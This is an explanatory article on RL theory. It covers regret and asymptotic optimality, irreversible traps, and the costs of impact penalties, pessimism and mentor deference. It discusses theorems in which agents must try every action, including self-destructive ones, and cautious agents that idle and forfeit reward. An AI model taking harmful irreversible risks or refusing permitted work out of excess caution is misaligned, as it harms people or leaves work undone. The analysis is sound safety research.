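# What caution costs a reinforcement-learning agent in the long run: regret and asymptotic optimality under impact penalties, pessimism and deference

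## What do regret and caution mean for a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring high reward. The agent observes its situation, acts, receives a number (the reward) and observes the situation that follows. It starts without an accurate description of its surroundings, so it has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. Many of these trials do no harm beyond taking a little time, but some could wreck a machine or injure a person, so researchers have proposed several ways of making the agent cautious. However, an agent that avoids unfamiliar actions may never find the good ones. Theorists measure the resulting loss of reward with two related notions, regret and asymptotic optimality, and their answer depends heavily on what they compare the agent with.

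### States, actions and horizons

Most of the theory models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains the parts of an MDP with everyday examples. The states are the situations the agent can be in, such as the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient. The actions are what the agent can do in each state, such as steer in some direction or prescribe a drug. For each state and action, transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and a reward function gives a number, usually scaled between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A learning agent's policy takes the whole history as input, since the agent should act differently once it has seen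 more.

An agent that plans ahead has to weigh rewards now against rewards later. It usually does this with a discount factor γ, a number below 1, by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. The value of a policy in a given state is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, a reward 69 steps away counts for about half, and no policy can have a value above 100 if rewards are at most 1 per step. This horizon differs from T, the number of steps over which an observer measures the agent's performance, so an agent may run for a million steps and never look more than a few hundred ahead.

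### Regret and the loss per step

Regret over T steps is the total reward that a comparison policy would have earned minus the total that the agent earned, both in expectation:

Regret(T) = E[total reward of the comparison policy] − E[total reward of the agent].

In the textbook case, the comparison policy is the optimal one, which has full knowledge of the environment from the first step. A learning agent will almost always fall short of it. If regret grows in proportion to the number of steps T, the average loss per step, which is regret divided by T, stays constant. If regret grows more slowly than T, written o(T), it is called sublinear, and the average loss per step goes to zero. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) formally defines learning an environment as having sublinear regret.

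Suppose that one cautious agent gives up 0.1 of reward at every step, permanently, while another has a regret of 100√T.

| Steps T | Regret 0.1T | Loss per step | Regret 100√T | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

The two agents have equal regret at one million steps. Before that, the agent with sublinear regret does worse, and at ten thousand steps its average loss of 1 per step is the largest possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A proved upper bound of 100√T would therefore rule out nothing in the first ten thousand steps. After one million steps, the sublinear agent's advantage grows without limit. Whether it overtakes the other agent soon enough to matter depends on the constant in front of √T, which the word "sublinear" does not specify.

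The square root comes from the reward lost while exploring, which is easiest to see in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state and several actions ("arms") of unknown average reward. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an agent that spends the first N of its T steps trying out K arms and then commits to whichever did best. Each inferior arm's average reward falls short of the best arm's by some amount Δ. The trial period adds N/K times the sum of these shortfalls to the regret. In each of the remaining T − N steps, the expected loss from having committed to an inferior arm by bad luck is at most Δ·exp(−NΔ²/4K) for each such arm. If N stays fixed, so does the chance of a wrong commitment, and the loss after committing grows in proportion to T. N therefore has to grow with T, but more slowly than T.

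Better algorithms spread their experiments over time. Chen and colleagues analyse one that favours arms whose reward might still turn out to be high, and prove that its regret is of order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on √(KT) by more than a constant factor. Such algorithms rely on optimism about whatever the agent has not yet tried, the opposite of caution.

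### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

Bounds like these assume a simple environment. For much wider classes, Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed a target that requires no rate. It uses the gap at each time t between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the agent's own policy, both given the agent's history so far. They rescale values to between 0 and 1 so that discounting alone cannot shrink the gap.

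- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero in every environment of the class.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over the first n steps goes to zero as n grows.

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up approaches zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate the difference between weak and strong asymptotic optimality with two bandit arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the probability of choosing the better arm to approach 1, while the weak version requires only that the share of steps spent on that arm approaches 1.

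Strong asymptotic optimality is hard to obtain. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy achieves it in every environment that a computer program could simulate. Randomness helps because it lets an agent keep exploring forever, with a probability that falls to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents the first agent that achieves it in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as the agent does not become ever more far-sighted. The agent explores more often when it expects to learn more. The theorem gives no time by which its performance will be close to optimal.

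Asymptotic optimality and sublinear regret are related, but neither implies the other in general. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that an agent whose expected gap goes to zero has sublinear regret if the environment allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting is well behaved. However, sublinear regret does not guarantee that the gap goes to zero. For example, an agent choosing between two arms with rewards of 0 and 1 might pull the worse arm on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It does this only 20 times in the first million steps, so its regret is 20. But the gap is at least 1 − γ on each of those steps and never settles at zero, so the agent is weakly but not strongly asymptotically optimal.

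Leike and colleagues also point out that when recovery is impossible, even the policy that is optimal for discounted reward can have linear regret. An agent that fully knows its environment may still take a small gain now that leads to a permanent loss beyond its effective horizon.

### Where the comparison starts after a mistake

Regret, as defined above, measures the agent against a comparison policy that follows its own trajectory from the first step. The gap in asymptotic optimality instead starts the comparison policy from the agent's current situation. This difference matters little in a bandit, where no pull changes the arms' later rewards, but it can matter a great deal in an environment where actions have lasting consequences.

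Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use an example with two actions. One leads to a state called Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where it is low forever. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 from the second step on. If the agent goes to Hell and the comparison policy goes to Heaven, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1 when each is scored on its own trajectory, or 999,999 over a million steps.

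Own-history regret compares policies from the situation the agent has already reached. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) defines it as the sum over time of V\*(sₜ) − Vᵗ(sₜ), where sₜ is the agent's state at step t, V\* is the optimal value from that state and Vᵗ is the value of what the agent will do from step t onwards. For the same agent, the difference at the first step is γ/(1−γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. At every later step it is zero, because all actions in Hell are equally bad and the agent can do no better. The total therefore stays at 99 however long the agent runs, and its average regret per step goes to zero even though it is ruined.

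Researchers who use this kind of measure openly acknowledge its limitations. He and colleagues note that an agent may get stuck in bad states early on, in which case their guarantee does not ensure a good policy. They regard this as a fundamental limitation of learning in discounted problems without restarts. Lattimore and Hutter concede that their definitions count an agent as optimal after it has walked into an inescapable "hell". Cohen and colleagues describe an agent in a trap as "(finally) acting optimally". The measure is still in common use. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) adopts it, rescaled by a factor of 1 − γ, as the standard definition for discounted problems.

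This comparison is defensible because it isolates how well the agent acts given its circumstances, and it allows theorems in environments where comparing separate trajectories would allow none. It is also harmless when the agent really does return to the start. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) assumes a reset action and judges policies from the initial state. Kosoy warns about a similar-looking version in which the calculation restarts in every episode but the world does not. The calculation then takes the damage from earlier episodes as given, so a policy that has entered a trap can still show sublinear regret.

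Researchers who study learning against a reacting opponent met the same difficulty. Ordinary regret in that field measures how much better a different sequence of moves would have done against the moves the opponent actually made. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) replaces this with "policy regret", in which the opponent also responds to the alternative moves. No bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, but a rate of T^(2/3) is possible when the memory is bounded.

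So two theorems that both prove sublinear regret can differ on the point that matters most for safety. Suppose an agent has probability p of falling, early on, into a state where it loses c reward per step forever. On separate trajectories, its regret against the optimal policy is then roughly pcT or more, so sublinear regret requires p to approach zero as T grows. A bound on own-history regret does not require this. The stronger guarantee is impossible without some assumption about irreversible mistakes, because the agent cannot tell whether an untried action leads to Heaven or Hell.

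### Which policy sets the standard

The choice of comparison policy matters as much as its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of practical problems, describes the benchmark as the best policy within a specified class. Whoever writes the theorem chooses that class.

Suppose a warehouse robot's optimal policy earns 0.9 per step by cutting across a walkway that people use. The best policy that keeps off the walkway earns 0.8, and the human operator, who is safe but slow, earns 0.7. The robot settles at 0.75. Over a million steps, its regret is 150,000 against the optimal policy, 50,000 against the best safe policy and −50,000 against the operator. The robot outperforms the operator, but its regret against the other two policies grows linearly.

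None of these standards suits every purpose. The optimal policy is optimal for the reward as written, so if that reward leaves out the danger to people on the walkway, part of the regret against it comes from caution the designer wanted. Using the best safe policy as the standard avoids this problem but requires the designer to define "safe" in advance. Using a mentor's policy requires no such definition, but a guarantee of doing at least as well as a mediocre mentor permits the agent to remain mediocre forever.

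Studies of agents with mentors judge the agent by different standards. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, whether or not the mentor is optimal. Cohen and colleagues prove that their agent, Mentee, at least matches its mentor in the limit. Kosoy compares the agent with the optimal policy and, to meet this harder standard, assumes that the mentor never enters traps and takes an optimal action with at least some small probability.

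### Four forms of caution

Under an impact penalty, the agent maximises its reward minus an amount proportional to how much an action changes the world or the agent's options. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. To measure how much the agent loses because of the penalty, one has to compute regret in the original reward, because an agent can maximise the penalised reward and still give up much of what the designer wanted.

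A safe fallback is an action or policy that the designer knows in advance to be acceptable, such as doing nothing. The agent departs from it only when it has good enough evidence that the alternative is acceptable too. This restricts the agent's choices without changing its reward.

A pessimistic agent keeps the models of its environment that the evidence hasn't ruled out. It picks the action with the highest value under the worst of these models, or under one deliberately chosen to be bad.

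When a deferring agent is unsure, it asks a mentor (a person or a trusted policy) to choose or demonstrate an action. Each request is a query. The reward does not include the mentor's time, so Plaut and colleagues count queries separately and require both the regret and the number of queries to be sublinear. They require subconstant regret for the risk of catastrophe, meaning that the total goes to zero as the planned number of steps T grows.

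## Why does every guarantee need an assumption about irreversible mistakes?

A learning agent normally improves because it can use what its mistakes have taught it. Some mistakes remove that possibility. Take the earlier choice between Heaven and Hell, which pays nothing on the first step and then 1 or 0 forever. In environment A, action 1 leads to Heaven and action 2 to Hell. In environment B, the two actions have traded places. The agent has observed nothing when it makes its choice, so it picks action 1 with the same probability p in both environments. Its regret against the optimal policy is

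- (1 − p)(T − 1) in environment A, and
- p(T − 1) in environment B.

The two add up to T − 1, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more, about half a million over a million steps. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the agent finds out which environment it is in only after one step, when it can no longer use the knowledge. Kosoy uses a version of this example to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, even with only two possible environments.

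Knowing the probabilities does not remove the difficulty either. An agent that correctly assigns 99% probability to environment A will choose action 1 and have an expected regret of 0.01(T − 1). This is one-fiftieth of the expected regret from a coin toss, but it still grows linearly with T.

Hell is an example of a trap, a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and that permanently lowers the reward it can achieve. In Kosoy's formal definition, an action enters a trap if it lowers the best average reward the agent can achieve as its horizon grows without limit (γ → 1). A robot that gets stuck for ten minutes has not entered a trap, because the delay does not change the average in that limit. A robot that smashes an irreplaceable vase has not entered one either, if it can earn just as much reward afterwards. Traps therefore include only irreversible changes that lower the achievable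 long-run reward, while an impact penalty usually targets other changes as well.

### Why waiting is not enough

A cautious designer might add a third action, "wait", which gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that waits forever never enters Hell, but it earns 0.5T while the optimal policy earns T − 1, so its regret is 0.5T − 1. Waiting for a while and choosing later is no better, because the agent learns nothing by waiting about which action leads where. No matter when it chooses, its regret averaged over the two environments is (T − 1)/2.

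A higher reward for waiting reduces the regret, but the regret still grows linearly. If waiting gives a reward of 0.9 per step, an agent that waits forever has a regret of 0.1T − 1, or 99,999 over a million steps, and no other plan has a lower average regret over the two environments. The same agent has zero regret if the comparison policy is the best one that never risks Hell, because that policy also waits forever. Caution alone therefore cannot produce sublinear regret against the optimal policy, though it can against a comparison policy that is equally cautious.

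A similar conflict can persist even after an agent has collected data, if its model of the world leaves out the relevant difference. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) studies planners that predict only the average next state. It constructs two environments in which these averages are identical. A direct crossing reaches the goal in both, but in one of them it leads to an irreversible outcome with probability p. A detour is always safe but takes longer. A planner that predicts only averages must behave the same way in both environments, so it either takes an unnecessary detour in one or risks the dangerous crossing in the other. For an episode of 100 time units, a crossing of 20 units and p = 0.1, the paper proves that the planner's combined loss over the two environments is at least 4 units. Under certain conditions, a planner that represents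 the separate outcomes has no loss in either environment. A better model helps here because the agent can observe a difference between the environments, whereas in the Heaven-or-Hell problem it cannot do so until it is too late to avoid the mistake.

Experiments also show that caution can increase regret when the danger is absent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents on a two-armed bandit that may contain a trap. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and chooses the arm with the better worst case. In a relatively safe world, it had substantially higher regret than agents that used an ordinary probability.

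### Agents that must try everything

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement, which even an agent in Hell satisfies, but it still forces an agent to take fatal risks. Cohen and colleagues proved this in a theorem they named "Curiosity Killed (or Incapacitated) the Strong Cat". If a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in an environment without a "heaven", then with probability 1 every event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible.

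The paper calls an event accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with probability at least ε. If the agent's destruction becomes inaccessible, there is eventually no such situation. The paper calls this incapacitation and compares it with a mental hospital, where staff know that patients can harm themselves even with a pen. It notes that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had any means of destroying itself.

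The No Heaven assumption states that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, the maximum. It still allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as such rewards do not fill most of its effective horizon. The proof works by contradiction, and the case of a single button is enough to show the idea:

1. Suppose the agent keeps meeting the button but presses it only five times and never again.
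2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the sixth press and then pays the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment, so the agent has to perform well in it too. As the agent never makes the sixth press, its experience is the same in both.
3. In the second environment, the best possible value is 1 whenever the button is available. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap between the two therefore never settles at zero, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.

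The same argument applies to any number of presses and, by induction, to longer courses of action. The agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that chance is below 1% after 5,000 attempts.

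The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. They may ignore opportunities that become ever rarer, so it covers only situations that take up a lasting share of their time. The No Heaven assumption is less important than it looks, since Cohen and colleagues report that all existing asymptotically optimal agents, including the strongly asymptotically optimal one they presented in 2019, try everything whether or not it holds.

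The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed, and a designer might accept a risk that arises only after millions of years. The theorem also depends on a very broad class of environments. An agent that has to succeed in every computable environment cannot dismiss the possibility that pressing a button for the sixth time will bring eternal bliss, even though this is very unlikely. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. A designer can make such experiments unnecessary by excluding these environments in advance, which amounts to supplying prior knowledge.

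### Agents that stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible, and maximises expected discounted reward under those probabilities. It therefore explores only when it expects to gain more reward from exploring than it loses. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000 and whose prior covers all computable environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that such an agent may never explore.

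A dogmatic prior can be built around any computable policy π, however poor. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. It spreads the small remainder over all other environments. While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and the normal mixture predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can lower the probability of punishment.

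The weights in the proof depend on a number ε. With ε = 0.05, the agent assigns a probability of about 95% to Hell after a deviation. Even if deviating would otherwise earn the maximum reward, its expected value is at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, so the agent will follow π as long as it expects a value above 0.05 from doing so. In a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on a policy that gets one bit in three right, although random guessing would get half of them right. The agent's estimate of its own policy's value still converges to the true value, but the agent learns nothing about the alternatives.

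Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural. But Cohen and colleagues show that an ordinary prior, with no threat of Hell, can produce the same behaviour. In their example, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that action 1 will never give a reward. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most 0.46, against 0.5 for action 0, so it stays with action 0. If action 1 starts giving a reward of 1 at step 150, the agent loses 0.5 per step from then on.

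AIXI with a horizon of one step is an exception. It considers only its next reward, so Hell does not deter it, and it succeeds at predicting bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces the problem to environments that do not allow recovery, because any Bayesian mixture over such environments is susceptible to dogmatic priors. Ergodic MDPs do allow recovery, since every policy keeps returning to every state, and in them a Bayes-optimal agent whose horizon keeps growing is strongly asymptotically optimal.

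Extra exploration also solves the problem, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws one environment at random from those it still considers possible and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But Cohen and colleagues show that Thompson sampling is one of the methods that will try everything. Leike and Hutter likewise object that BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added exploration, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They add that an agent can become weakly asymptotically optimal by entering a trap, where the best policy is easy to find.

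A Bayes-optimal agent is not reliably safe either. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) notes that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. An agent whose prior makes a fatal action look promising will take it. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when further exploration is not worth the risk. Their theorem supports this, but whether a particular agent stops at the right point depends on how well its prior fits the world.

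### Three ways out

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make guarantees possible into three groups: all errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, and the agent can get external help. Any one of these would solve the Heaven-or-Hell problem.

| Assumption | Change to the problem | Regret over T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable errors | A route from Hell to Heaven takes D steps on average | At most about D |
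| Recoverable errors | The agent returns to the start every H steps | At most H − 1 |
| Prior knowledge | The agent knows which action leads to Hell | 0 |
| External help | A mentor who knows the way answers one query | 0 |

In the second group, some researchers assume that the agent knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, and others assume that it knows a safe policy in advance. In the third group, the agent learns from a mentor what it could not safely find out alone. The last two groups are closely related. Kosoy argues that an agent cannot overcome traps without some prior knowledge, and that asking a person is a way to transfer knowledge that is too complex or intuitive to write down.

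The most common assumption by far is that mistakes are recoverable. Plaut and colleagues group own-history regret and asymptotic optimality with this assumption, since neither counts losses that the agent cannot recover.

### How the diameter limits the cost of a mistake

The usual way to formalise recoverability is to limit how long it takes to get from one state to another. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the diameter D of an MDP for this purpose. D is the longest average time that the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, over all pairs of states. An MDP with a finite diameter is communicating.

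The communicating condition is weaker than ergodicity, which requires every state to recur under every policy. A robot that can stand still forever is not in an ergodic MDP, but it may well be in a communicating one. Cohen and colleagues, however, use "ergodic" to mean what others call communicating. Plaut and colleagues study the general class of multichain MDPs, which allow states that the agent can never reach again.

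In a communicating MDP, a bad action costs at most about D steps of reward, because the agent can get back to a good state in that time. This makes optimism affordable. Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, keeps a set of MDPs that fit the data so far and follows the best policy for the most favourable of them. If the policy disappoints, the new data shrink the set. For S states and A actions, UCRL2's regret is at most

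34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The authors also proved that for any algorithm there is an MDP with the same S, A and D in which its expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT), provided that T ≥ DSA and the other quantities are not too small.

The lower bound comes from a problem with a poor state, where the reward is 0, and a good state, where it is 1. Nearly every action in the poor state leads to the good one with probability δ = 4/D (this δ is unrelated to the one above). A single special action does so with probability δ + ε. The problem contains many copies of the poor state, so the special action is one of a number of candidates proportional to SA. An agent that does not find it loses about εD/16 reward per step. The proof sets ε proportional to 1/√T, so that T steps are never enough to identify the special action reliably. Multiplying the loss per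 step by T gives regret of order √T.

The two bounds are far apart in practice. With 100 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 50 and a million steps, the lower bound is about 3,350, or 0.3% of the maximum reward. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound is about two billion, although an agent cannot lose more than one million. For the same problem, Jaksch and colleagues' formula guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step only after about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, which would take 72 years at a million steps per second. UCRL2 may perform far better than the theorem guarantees.

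Later algorithms have reduced the upper bound to the order of √(DSAT), apart from logarithmic factors. Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019) achieved this with UCRL-V in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) achieved the same bound, but its proof requires T to exceed the eighth power of an expression containing D³S, which is more than 10⁷⁸ steps in the example with 100 states.

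All these bounds depend on the number of states, which is enormous for an agent that sees through a camera. Theorists can remove this dependence by assuming that similar states behave similarly. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2012 result of this kind by Ortner and Ryabko, in which regret grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2) when n numbers describe each state. At that rate, with n = 10, the agent needs about four million times as many steps to halve its average loss, even though all its mistakes are recoverable.

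### What a finite diameter assumes away

Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous when the diameter is infinite. A single harmless state that the agent cannot reach is enough to make it infinite. UCRL2 keeps assuming that such a state might give the maximum reward and that some action might lead there with a tiny probability, so it never settles on the optimal policy.

A very large diameter affects an agent almost as badly as a trap. When T equals DSA, the lower bound is 0.015T, so an agent whose running time is short compared with the time needed to recover can lose a fixed share of all reward. The agent also cannot easily check the assumption. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) describes a state from which every action escapes with the same very small probability. Suppose there are 10 actions, the agent has tried each 1,000 times, and the probability of escape is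 1 in 20,000. There is then about a 60% chance that the agent has seen no escapes, in which case its data look exactly as they would in a true trap. For this reason, the paper's guarantee covers the communicating part of an MDP, and the paper shows that the guarantee cannot be extended to such outlying states without further information about them.

Cohen and colleagues make a related objection to the whole approach. An algorithm designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because its design ignores catastrophes. By contrast, many algorithms designed for normally distributed noise still work tolerably when the real noise differs slightly.

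Recoverability is still the standard assumption in the most precise results available. The √(DSAT) bound concerns the worst MDP for a given T. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) fixes one communicating MDP, M, and lets T grow. It considers consistent algorithms, whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T in every MDP of the class, and shows that their regret in M is at least K(M)·log T, up to smaller terms. This is compatible with the worst-case bound because the worst MDP changes with T, and its special action becomes harder to detect as T grows, while M stays the same.

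The constant K(M) is the lowest price of sufficient information. Boone and Maillard illustrate it with an MDP made of two loops. The inner loop pays 2 per step on average and the outer loop pays 1, with random noise. A second MDP is identical except that its outer loop pays 2.1. An agent that stays on the inner loop cannot tell the two apart, so it has to keep visiting the outer loop to rule out the second. In general,

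K(M) = the minimum of Σ μ(x)Δ(x), subject to Σ μ(x)·KLₓ(M‖M′) ≥ 1 for every confusing model M′.

Here x is a pair of a state and an action, and μ(x) is how often the agent explores it, in units of log T. Δ(x) is the reward lost by each visit, and KLₓ measures how much evidence one visit provides against M′. A confusing model agrees with M on every pair that optimal play keeps returning to, but has different optimal policies. The frequencies μ also have to fit the MDP's transitions, since an agent can leave a state only as often as it enters it. In general, computing K(M) is harder than solving NP-complete problems, under standard assumptions.

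Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, then presented an algorithm whose regret matches K(M)·log T to leading order in every communicating MDP, without resets. This settles the leading term for a fixed MDP. But Boone and Maillard assume that every MDP in the class is communicating, which excludes any model where the outer loop contains a trap. The agent therefore never has to consider whether an informative visit could trap it. If the class included such models, the repeated visits that keep regret logarithmic could leave the agent permanently stuck.

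### What resets assume away

Periodic resets limit how much reward a mistake can lose, without any condition on the MDP. If the agent returns to the start every H steps, a wrong choice between Heaven and Hell affects only the rest of that episode, and the agent can choose correctly in every later one. With H = 1,000, its total regret is at most 999, even over a million steps. UCRL2 also runs in "episodes", but these are the periods between policy updates, and the environment does not reset when one ends.

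A reset has to restore everything that matters for later reward. This is easy in a board game or a simulator. A company can replace a crashed delivery robot with a new one, but it cannot undo an injury to a pedestrian. Even where resets work, an agent can make many fatal mistakes during training and still meet the theoretical guarantee, as long as the mistakes become rare. According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve sublinear regret in this setting for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

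Kosoy considers this unacceptable for spacecraft, surgery or rescue work if a simulation misses details of the physical world and so cannot train the agent reliably. Plaut and colleagues make a similar point about training in a laboratory where every error is recoverable. They argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once people use it, and nobody resets the world then.

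## What does a fixed impact penalty cost over time?

Resets and short recovery times limit how much reward an agent loses while it is still learning. But an impact penalty changes what the agent learns to do, so even in a world without traps, the agent can keep losing reward at every step after it has finished learning. The loss per step depends on the penalty weight λ and on which policies are available in the environment.

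### A bound on the loss per step

Let J(π) be the average reward per step that a policy π earns in the long run, and let C(π) ≥ 0 be its average impact per step, in whatever measure the designer has chosen. Suppose that all mistakes are recoverable, so that neither average depends on where the agent starts. Write π₀ for the policy with the highest J, and πₚ for the policy with the highest penalised value J − λC. On the penalised value, πₚ does at least as well as π₀:

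J(πₚ) − λC(πₚ) ≥ J(π₀) − λC(π₀).

Rearranging gives

J(π₀) − J(πₚ) ≤ λ[C(π₀) − C(πₚ)] ≤ λC(π₀).

The learned policy's average reward therefore falls short of the optimum by at most λ times the reward-optimal policy's impact. If that impact is small, even a heavy penalty reduces reward only slightly. The same argument works for discounted total reward.

An environment with three policies shows how the actual loss behaves below this bound. Per step, the bold policy has a reward of 1 and an impact of 0.5, the mild policy has a reward of 0.9 and an impact of 0.1, and the idle policy has zero reward and zero impact.

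| λ | Penalised value: bold | Mild | Idle | Agent's choice | Reward lost over 10,000 steps | Total impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0 | bold | 0 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | mild | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0.4 | 0 | mild | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | −4 | −0.1 | 0 | idle | 10,000 | 0 |

The agent switches from bold to mild at λ = 0.25, giving up 0.1 of reward to reduce impact by 0.4. It switches from mild to idle at λ = 9, giving up another 0.9 of reward to avoid the remaining 0.1 of impact. Between these two values it earns 0.1 less reward per step than it would with bold, so raising λ from 1 to 5 changes neither its reward nor its impact. Just above 9, the loss rises tenfold to 1 per step.

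When λ is below 0.25, the penalty doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so the agent loses no reward. A penalty that loses no reward can be useful only when two policies earn the same reward but differ in impact, because then even a tiny λ breaks the tie. A fixed λ also can't produce an intermediate result. An agent that split its time equally between bold and mild would have an average impact of 0.3 and lose only 0.05 per step, but no fixed λ makes it prefer this mixture. At exactly 0.25 it is indifferent, and at any other value it strictly prefers a single policy.

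### What learning can and cannot remove

A learning agent does not start with πₚ, so its regret also includes what it loses while finding that policy. Let G be the highest average reward, J(π₀), and let Gₚ be the highest penalised value. Over T steps the agent collects some total reward and causes some total impact. Leaving aside a constant for the starting state, its regret on the original reward is

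Regret(T) = T·G − E[total reward],

and its regret on the penalised reward is

Penalised regret(T) = T·Gₚ − E[total reward] + λ·E[total impact].

Subtracting one from the other gives

Regret(T) = T(G − Gₚ) + Penalised regret(T) − λ·E[total impact].

With λ = 1 in the example, G is 1 and Gₚ is 0.8. Suppose the agent idles for the first 500 of 10,000 steps and then follows the mild policy. The gap between the optimal values contributes 10,000 × 0.2 = 2,000, the penalised regret is 500 × 0.8 = 400, and the accumulated impact is 9,500 × 0.1 = 950. The regret on the original reward is 2,000 + 400 − 950 = 1,450. A perfect learner would have no penalised regret and an accumulated impact of 1,000, so its regret on the original reward would be 1,000.

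A better learning algorithm can reduce only the penalised regret. An agent whose penalised regret grows as √T still loses close to 0.1 per step after a million steps, and any theorem about its learning speed describes how fast it approaches a target that is 0.1 per step below the optimum. Mistakes under the penalised objective can even reduce regret on the original reward. If the agent spends those first 500 steps on the bold policy, its penalised regret is 150, but its regret on the original reward is 950, which is less than the perfect learner's.

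More generally, suppose that every low-impact policy loses at least δ per step compared with the best policy. An agent that spends a share q of its time on such policies then has a regret of at least qδT, because it cannot earn more than the best policy in the remaining time. In the example, δ is 0.1, so an agent that avoids the bold policy for 10% of the time has a regret of at least 100 over 10,000 steps and 10,000 over a million. In an MDP with many states, the same bound holds apart from a constant, if δ measures how much a low-impact action reduces the best reward achievable in the long run. No agent can therefore have sublinear regret on the original reward and also stay low-impact for a fixed share of the time. This argument does not depend on the penalty, so it also applies to other forms of caution.

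### Attainable utility preservation

The best-known way to measure impact is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*. They wanted a factory robot to avoid breaking equipment or injuring workers even if its designers had not listed these harms. Such harm usually makes many other goals harder to achieve, so AUP measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them.

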